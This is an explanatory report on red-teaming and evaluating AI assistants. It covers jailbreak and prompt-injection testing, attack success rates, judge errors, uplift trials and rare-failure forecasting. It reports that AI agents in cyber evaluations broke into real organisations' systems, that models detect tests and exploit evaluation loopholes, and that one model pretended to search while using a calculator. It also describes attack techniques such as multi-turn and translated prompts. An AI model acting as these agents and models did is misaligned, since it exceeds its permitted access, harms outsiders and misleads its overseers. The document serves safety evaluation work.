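FAR.AI's test scored what models wrote in a chat. An agent can also fail through its actions, so its testers need to build a test environment where it can act. For the pharmacy's assistant, they might copy the mailbox, order database and refund tool, using invented customers. They then give the assistant an ordinary task, such as answering emails, and hide instructions in one of the emails. The judge checks the refund log as well as the replies, because the assistant could answer one customer well after refunding another who was owed nothing.

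Each test produces a record of every tool call, so the engineers can see where the agent went wrong. The tests are expensive because someone has to build the environment and reset it after each run, and a single task can require many calls to the model.

Models vary widely in how well they withstand such tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's prompt injection tracker. Within 15 attacks, the testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, so readers have reason to question its independence. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes, and the results show no sign of favouring Nvidia, whose model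 came last.

Tests of AI agents can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September, by which time Anthropic had halted its external cyber evaluations. Testers therefore need to check that the test environment is properly isolated before they run a capable agent in it.

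### Conditions that change the result

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on how the team tests it, and the team's level of access makes a large difference. Davies found that models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. One reason is that a developer that hosts a model can screen its inputs and outputs, whereas someone who runs their own copy can leave the screening out.

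Testers also have to decide whether to attack the model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with them on measures what a determined user could get from the product, while testing with them off measures what the model is capable of, and so how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. Readers can't interpret a result without knowing which version the team attacked. Feffer and colleagues found that companies sometimes gave experts a version without guardrails, while crowds could reach the models only through the developer's interface.

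The length of the conversation can change which model looks safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a study in which Cisco, a maker of network and security products, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks that continued over several messages. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate of all in longer conversations, about 8%, so a buyer who saw only the single-prompt scores could have rejected it.

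A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. Grok 4.1 Fast can be set to reason before answering. In Cisco's longer conversations, attacks succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off and about half as often with it on. FAR.AI ran its final checks with every model at a high reasoning level, so its results may make a product that uses a lower level look safer than it is.

Testers' instructions also affect what they find. NIST's pilot asked participants to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as possible, which gave them little reason to spend a long time on one difficult attack. Feffer and colleagues note that developers often set a broad goal hoping for varied results, but hurried testers can end up repeating easy attacks. A narrow goal reduces variety but makes it more likely that someone will try a difficult attack.

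Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Both behaviours make testing less reliable. Testers will miss problems in a model that behaves better when its input looks like a test, so they have an incentive to make their scenarios realistic. The pharmacy's testers, for example, would benefit from writing emails with the typing errors, irrelevant details and bad temper of real customers.

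### Harms that testers don't think of

A red team tends to look for harms it already has in mind. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate the hostile prompt datasets that red teams use. They found that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who uses a model, in what setting, and through what kind of interaction. Depending on their training, some practitioners treated red teaming as exploration and others as sorting outputs into categories. Citing earlier research, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that most of the datasets rely on English prompts and that institutions in richer countries create the overwhelming majority.

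At the hospital, a team with such a dataset might spend weeks trying to extract dangerous recipes from the assistant. The team might never check how it responds when a mother describes her child's symptoms in a mixture of Somali and English over ten messages. Her case involves no attacker and no forbidden topic, but a wrong answer could hurt the child. Interviews with 22 people help explain how a competent team could miss harms like this, but they can't show how often red teams do.

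Kennedy and colleagues summarise similar complaints about testing within companies. In-house teams may know too much about the system, share too many assumptions, and use the developer's categories of harm rather than the users'. General lists of risks can also be too vague for a particular country or use. Kennedy and colleagues respond by recruiting more widely. In late 2024, they helped Singapore's government run a challenge on bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. The exercise provided data for new benchmarks.

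People who speak a language and know its stereotypes will plausibly notice biased answers that an English-speaking team would miss. However, Kennedy and colleagues don't compare the public's findings with those of an in-house team on the same models, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test. Beforehand, the team states which version of the model it will attack, which threats it will look for and what blind spots its members may have. During the test, it records its members' time, tools and access, and whether these match what a real adversary would have. Afterwards, it states who will see the results, who will fix the problems and how anyone will know that the fixes work. The answers let outsiders see what the team didn't try, though a team can answer every question and still miss an important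 harm.

Another proposal would standardise how people rate findings. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The draft focuses on cyberattacks, and the forum advises against relying on it yet. A shared scale could help developers decide which findings to fix first, though it wouldn't broaden what red teams search for.

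Outsiders also face practical obstacles. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, warns in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that trying to get harmful output from a model violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, but Gleave reports that developers still dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. Volunteers without such contacts have less influence and take a greater legal risk, so inviting the public to test a model is of limited use unless the developer also gives them permission and a place to report what they find.

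## What does a successful attack prove?

Suppose a tester at the hospital logs in as one invented patient and gets the assistant to show her a page from another invented patient's record. If her colleagues can reproduce this, they know the assistant can leak records to somebody with an ordinary login. A thousand earlier failed attempts don't weaken this conclusion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe red teaming used this way as a type of "existence proof".

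A successful attack proves only that the system failed under the conditions of the test. A leak from last month's model may not occur in the version that patients use now. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) lists what another researcher would need to repeat a test, including the model's version, instructions and settings; what the attacker could access or change; every prompt and reply in order; and the version and instructions of any automated judge. The hospital's tester should also keep the search tool's log to check whether the model retrieved a leaked medical record, because a language model can invent a convincing one.

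A real finding may not reproduce on the next try, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Chouldechova and colleagues sometimes got different replies to the same prompt even with a setting that should have removed the randomness. If an attack works on 5% of tries, ten repeats will all fail about 60% of the time. Reporting that an attack worked on 3 of 60 tries is therefore more useful than reporting only that it worked.

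The hospital can't tell from a single leak, even a well-documented one, how often the assistant leaks records, whether a rival product would be safer, or whether a patient would come to harm.

### What a success rate estimates

Red teams usually report frequency as an attack success rate, and buyers then compare the rates of different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many such comparisons are unsound. In their medical example, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one, and doctors use these figures to estimate how future patients would fare. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

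An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, in this case of the probability that an attack succeeds. Three choices define that probability:

- **The success criteria** state what counts as a failure of the system, such as revealing any detail from another patient's record. In the test, a judge stands in for these criteria and may apply them wrongly.
- **The distribution of goals** describes what attackers would ask for, and how often. The test prompts are supposed to be a sample from it.
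- **The conditions** cover the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for instance, assumes attacks that don't adapt to the target.

The team also needs a rule for combining several tries at the same goal.

A comparison of two attack success rates has to meet two conditions. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim if both were known exactly. The second is measurement validity, which means that the judge and the prompts measure those probabilities. A larger sample makes each estimate more precise, but it can't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

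The choice of prompts alone can make a comparison invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large study of jailbreaks. Several of those filed under adult content were harmless, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's team judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. A higher rate on politics than on crime also can't show that the model is weaker on politics, because the political prompts may be easier to answer without breaking a rule.

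### The best of many tries

Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. A tester who tries once has a 2% chance of success. With the same model and the same attack, a tester who tries 50 times and counts the request as a success if any attempt works has a chance of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

This arithmetic undermines some published comparisons. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival method that adds text to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the test of the rival method used one reply per request. The test of Huang's method used 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring program picked the most promising. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of the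 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

To test how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. They used the original 100 requests and 49 settings, but sampled 49 replies to each request under each setting. On the larger model, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. On the smaller model, the single-reply rate also rose somewhat with temperature.

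The average can stay flat while the best-of-many rate rises because temperature changes how success is spread across requests. If two of 100 requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the single-try rate and the best-of-50 rate are both 2%. If all 100 requests instead succeed 2% of the time, the single-try rate is still 2%, but the best-of-50 rate is about 64%. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 toward the second case, making many requests less likely to succeed but giving a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded.

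A jailbreak that gets many tries should be compared with asking the same question without a jailbreak equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the smaller Llama 2 model each of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions 50 times, at a very high temperature and with no jailbreak. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and some of the questions were harmless.

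Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 more plainly harmful requests, using the default temperature of a popular program for running models. Llama 2 refused all 50 when asked once. When each request was tried 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of them. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%.

The number of tries each attack gets can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on the model Vicuna, one that wraps the request in a story and one that keeps rewording it. The story scored 32% with one reply, and the rewording scored 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five replies, the story scored 66% and the rewording 16%. The number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one. The researchers also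 ran the experiment only once.

Which success rate matters more depends on the threat. The hospital should look at the single-try rate if it worries about patients who stumble on a leak by asking an ordinary question, but the best-of-many rate is closer to the real risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several numbers of tries, which would also show the hospital how much it could gain by locking an account after a few suspicious requests.

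### When the judge is wrong

One attack in the study by Nguyen and colleagues translates a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Across three models, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a stock phrase of refusal counted as a success. The rate was 2.7% when a language model scored the replies, also taking into account how specific and convincing they were. The attack ranked first of eight by the first method and last by the second. The researchers then read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

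More careful judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, and counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse.

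A judge's accuracy can also change between studies. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that the judge StrongREJECT found only 25.71% of the successful attacks in one of these sets. Mu's results for the same set imply that it found at least 74%. Mu ran most of the judges, including StrongREJECT, on one shared language model, so a different underlying model may explain the gap. In the *JailMeter* test, another judge found 98.63% of the successful attacks, but only 29.09% of the replies it flagged were real successes.

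False positives inflate the measured success rate more when a test counts the best of many tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks would report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if every attack had failed. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent.

A judge's errors can also make the safer of two systems look less safe. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts on each of two assistants. Assistant A refuses curtly, while assistant B tends to write a long, friendly reply that leaves out anything harmful. The judge often mistakes B's replies for compliance.

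| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeeded | 200 | 100 |
| Real successes that the judge caught (90%) | 180 | 90 |
| Failed attacks that the judge counted as successes | 16 of 800 (2%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Reported attack success rate | 19.6% | 27.0% |

B is twice as safe as A by this measure, but the report makes it look worse. The numbers are invented, and the general formula is:

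reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Even if a judge is equally accurate on two systems, the measured attack success rates can differ when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true rate is 50% for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

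Something similar has happened with real models. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge scored the responses. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku looked safer than Sonnet under the first judge and more vulnerable under the second.

The team can correct for these errors if people label a sample of replies from each system. For B, the team would find that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 20% of failures as successes. Rearranging the formula gives a true success rate of (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. Pooling the labels from both systems would hide the difference in the judge's errors, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues want those errors reported separately for each system and each type of attack.

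Another approach is to choose a judge that rarely raises a false alarm. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes one that replaces the open-ended verdict with simpler tasks, even though it will miss some successful jailbreaks. Such a judge suits a comparison of attacks but is less suitable for a hospital looking for leaks, because staff can dismiss a false alarm after reading the reply but may never look at a leak that the judge missed.

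### From harmful output to harm

Some outputs are harmful in themselves. An assistant that shows a man his ex-wife's test results has breached her privacy, and nobody needs an experiment to establish the harm. Instructions for a dangerous activity can cause harm only if they are correct and somebody is able to follow them, and they matter less if that person could have found them with a search engine.

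Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears and rarely check what people could do without the model. They recommend uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system increases people's ability to do something harmful. Some participants work with ordinary tools such as web search, and others also have the AI. The AI also attempts the tasks alone, to show whether participants add anything to its answers. The uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. If 10% succeed with web search alone and 15% succeed when they also have the AI, the uplift is 1.5.

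If nobody succeeds without the AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has given people a new capability. In a small study, though, one lucky participant could make the ratio infinite.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. The result depends heavily on which tasks they choose, as two studies published in February 2026 show.

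*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with language models, mostly from mid-2025 or earlier, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The groups were small. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with programming experience did longer tasks. The models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

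### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus that makes cells glow.

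Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five (6.6%) without them, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, but this difference fell just short of significance.

So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

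They therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after the trial, and estimated that a novice with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the language models might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. Participants with language models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

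Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, and want researchers to show that any effect is smaller than some level of concern, such as a fivefold uplift. The trial's interval ends well below fivefold, so the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give these novices that large an advantage on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence against a doubling. We can also infer little from it about a whole weapons project, because the trial gave the novices an equipped laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate tasks.

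The trial is also evidence of how much a jailbreak would have helped. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests and answers, were off, so the participants already had much of what an attacker would gain by getting past them. For a novice in mid-2025, defeating those classifiers would probably have brought a modest practical benefit, even if a red team could produce many pages of alarming text by doing so.

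This conclusion may not extend to newer models. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

How far the result generalizes depends on why the models helped so little. One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. If so, a model that writes better text might not change much. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models'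 answers often "looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. The trial is therefore a poor basis for reassurance about current systems, but more accurate advice doesn't establish that novices would now succeed. Only another trial could show how much their lack of practical skill still holds them back.

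Such trials take months, and developers release new models much faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier studies with people. For laboratory work, very little data exists to fit the formula. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and most of those had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both.

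## What does a test that finds nothing prove?

Suppose a company wants to sell the hospital's assistant to other hospitals. It tests the assistant on 10,000 questions picked at random from those that patients have sent, and no answer reveals another patient's record. The new customers will together receive about 100 million similar questions, and the company wants to know how many leaks to expect.

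### The highest failure rate a clean result allows

If each answer has the same probability p of leaking a record, independently of the others, the chance that n answers in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so:

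upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

With 10,000 clean answers, the limit is 3 in 10,000. The company's result is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 leaks among the 100 million questions. To bring the limit down to one leak, the company would need 300 million clean answers, which is three times the number of questions its customers will ever ask.

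This is a 95% limit because a company that always calculates it this way will set it below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The chance that this assistant's true rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how safe the assistant seemed before the test.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should shift such a prior belief. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics is elementary and easy to check. Kaur compares an "elevated risk" hypothesis, under which 1 in 1,000 test prompts makes the model produce harmful output, with an "acceptable risk" hypothesis, under which 1 in 2,000 does. The test has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

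A model with the elevated rate would get through all 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time, and a model with the acceptable rate 77% of the time. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77

To update a belief, we multiply its odds by this ratio. Someone who thought elevated risk was as likely as not (odds of 1 to 1) should now put the odds at 0.77 to 1, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 43.5%.

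The same reasoning tells a developer how large a test has to be. If p₁ is the elevated rate, p₀ the acceptable rate and t the likelihood ratio that the developer wants to reach, the number of clean trials needed is:

n ≥ ln t / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]

When both rates are small and p₀ is half of p₁, this is roughly 2 ln(1/t) / p₁, so a failure that is ten times rarer requires a test ten times as large. Kaur gives these sample sizes:

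| Elevated rate (the acceptable rate is half of it) | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column would suit a regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

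A clean result is strong evidence when the failure would be common in an unsafe model. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, 520 clean prompts bring even odds of elevated risk down to about 7%. Tests are far too small to give strong evidence about rare failures. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If nobody can run more than 100,000, no clean result can halve the odds of elevated risk when an unsafe model would fail on 1 prompt in 100,000. Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence in such cases. Nobody has good figures for how often models produce the most dangerous kinds of output, so it is hard to say which row of the table applies to them.

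Kaur also claims that, above a certain failure rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure doesn't always count against the model. If the riskier model fails on 1% of prompts and the safer one on 0.5%, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts from the first and two or three from the second. A single failure is fewer than either, so it is also evidence for the safer hypothesis, though weaker than a clean result. By Kaur's formulas, a single failure counts against the model and is still weaker evidence than a clean result only when the riskier model's failure rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. And if the hospital can't tolerate even one leak, a reproduced leak is enough to show that the model is unacceptable, whatever its failure rate.

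### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

The likelihood ratio also applies to skilled red teams. Suppose a team breaks 90% of the unsafe systems it attacks and 10% of the acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new system, the ratio is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or 1/9, which lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If unsafe systems fail on 1 in 1,000 benchmark prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the probability by the same amount.

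A second team also breaks 90% of unsafe systems, but it breaks 90% of acceptable ones too, perhaps because its judge counts harmless replies as successes. Its failure to break a new system is no evidence that the system is acceptable, because it fails equally often against both kinds. Both teams could advertise a 90% attack success rate against unsafe systems, but the first team's failure to break a system is useful evidence because that team breaks acceptable systems less often than unsafe ones.

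These rates are invented, and few developers measure the real ones. The hospital could estimate the first by planting a known leak in a copy of its assistant and counting how many independent teams find it. Kaur calls this a positive control, and says that AI companies often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A planted leak may be easier to find than a real one, so the estimate may overstate the testers' ability. The second rate is harder to measure because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable.

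The hospital also has to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would start over with a different tester who knows nothing about the first attempt.

### Where real tests depart from the assumptions

The rule of three treats 10,000 answers as 10,000 independent results. But developers often produce test prompts by rewording a smaller number of templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts count as only about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3 to about 10 in 10,000.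 Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide and prefers a statistical model of the dependence.

Tests that take only one reply per prompt can also miss failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The judge may have wrongly marked some replies as harmful, and such mistakes add up over so many tries. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

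Test questions may also differ from the ones that users ask. A clean result on one set of questions puts no limit on the failure rate for another set unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The difference is partly deliberate, because the benchmarks imitate people with bad intentions, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check the imitation against.

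OpenAI has tried to close this gap by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. An automated judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each new model's release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with those in real use. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

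The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this gap to differences between the test environment and the live product, and much less of it to changes in what users asked. If such differences can make a test miss most cases of a known behaviour, the hospital should be cautious about applying a clean result to a new setup. Its limit of 3 in 10,000 applies to the version it tested, and the result may change when someone connects another tool, updates the model or rewrites its instructions.

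Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose questions at random. Suppose 1 question in 10,000 makes the assistant leak. Ordinary patients will rarely ask it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it. The attacker's success rate could then be close to 100%, even though the company's limit is correct for ordinary use.

Failures often do cluster in this way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models on huge numbers of variations of simple maths problems. In one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. This pattern is harmless in a maths problem, but a similar one would help an attacker looking for a leak.

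Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, which, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns, can invalidate the result.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even a perfectly realistic test will usually miss a failure that is rare enough. If a system fails once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each trial than whether the system failed.

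In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 can look safe when a tester tries it once. The highest probabilities in a small test follow a fairly regular pattern, which the researchers extend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

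Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third for queries that are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the exponent is about −2.67 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and about −1.78 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. To find the pattern in real data, Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities with two logarithms and fit a straight line to the ten highest results.

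They tested the method on 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were probably far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the results. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

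Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because this takes much less computation than sampling many replies. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time. Jones and colleagues assumed throughout that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model.

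Angell and colleagues offer a way to estimate elicitation probabilities from full replies that needs fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it complies more readily, sample replies from this unsafe version, then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so the company could use it only on a model it runs itself.

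Their results also show that rewording a request can greatly change its estimated risk. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make a harmful reply more likely. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the riskiest paraphrase. The lower figure is uncertain, because the researchers checked their method against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request. They then used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%, but this was a fairly easy test because both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

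Kim and colleagues instead use the fact that failures cluster. Their program samples inputs at random, then concentrates on inputs similar to those that caused errors. It gives these results less weight to correct for oversampling. In the best case, the program needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to measure a failure rate equally precisely. But if the first samples contain no failures, the program has nothing to guide its later sampling. The researchers also left out cases in which failures were too rare to measure.

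A more recent method can start without any failures, but it works only for behaviour that comes in degrees. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive replies. Their program might keep the prompts that produced the longest tenth of replies, try variations on them, and again keep the longest tenth. After three such steps, the replies are so long that only 1 in 1,000 random prompts would produce them. The researchers applied the method to ten models with published weights and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 queries.

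The method would be harder to apply to leaks of patient records, because a leak has no obvious halfway point. The estimated probabilities also refer to an artificial set of prompts, which the program builds by turning random numbers into strings of words and word fragments. Eshra and colleagues say these figures are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions but shouldn't be read as failure rates in real use.

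### Turning a failed search into a price

When a test against deliberate attackers finds nothing, the result can support an estimate of what an attack would cost. Timm and colleagues estimated this cost at more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, after their search found no universal jailbreak on either model.

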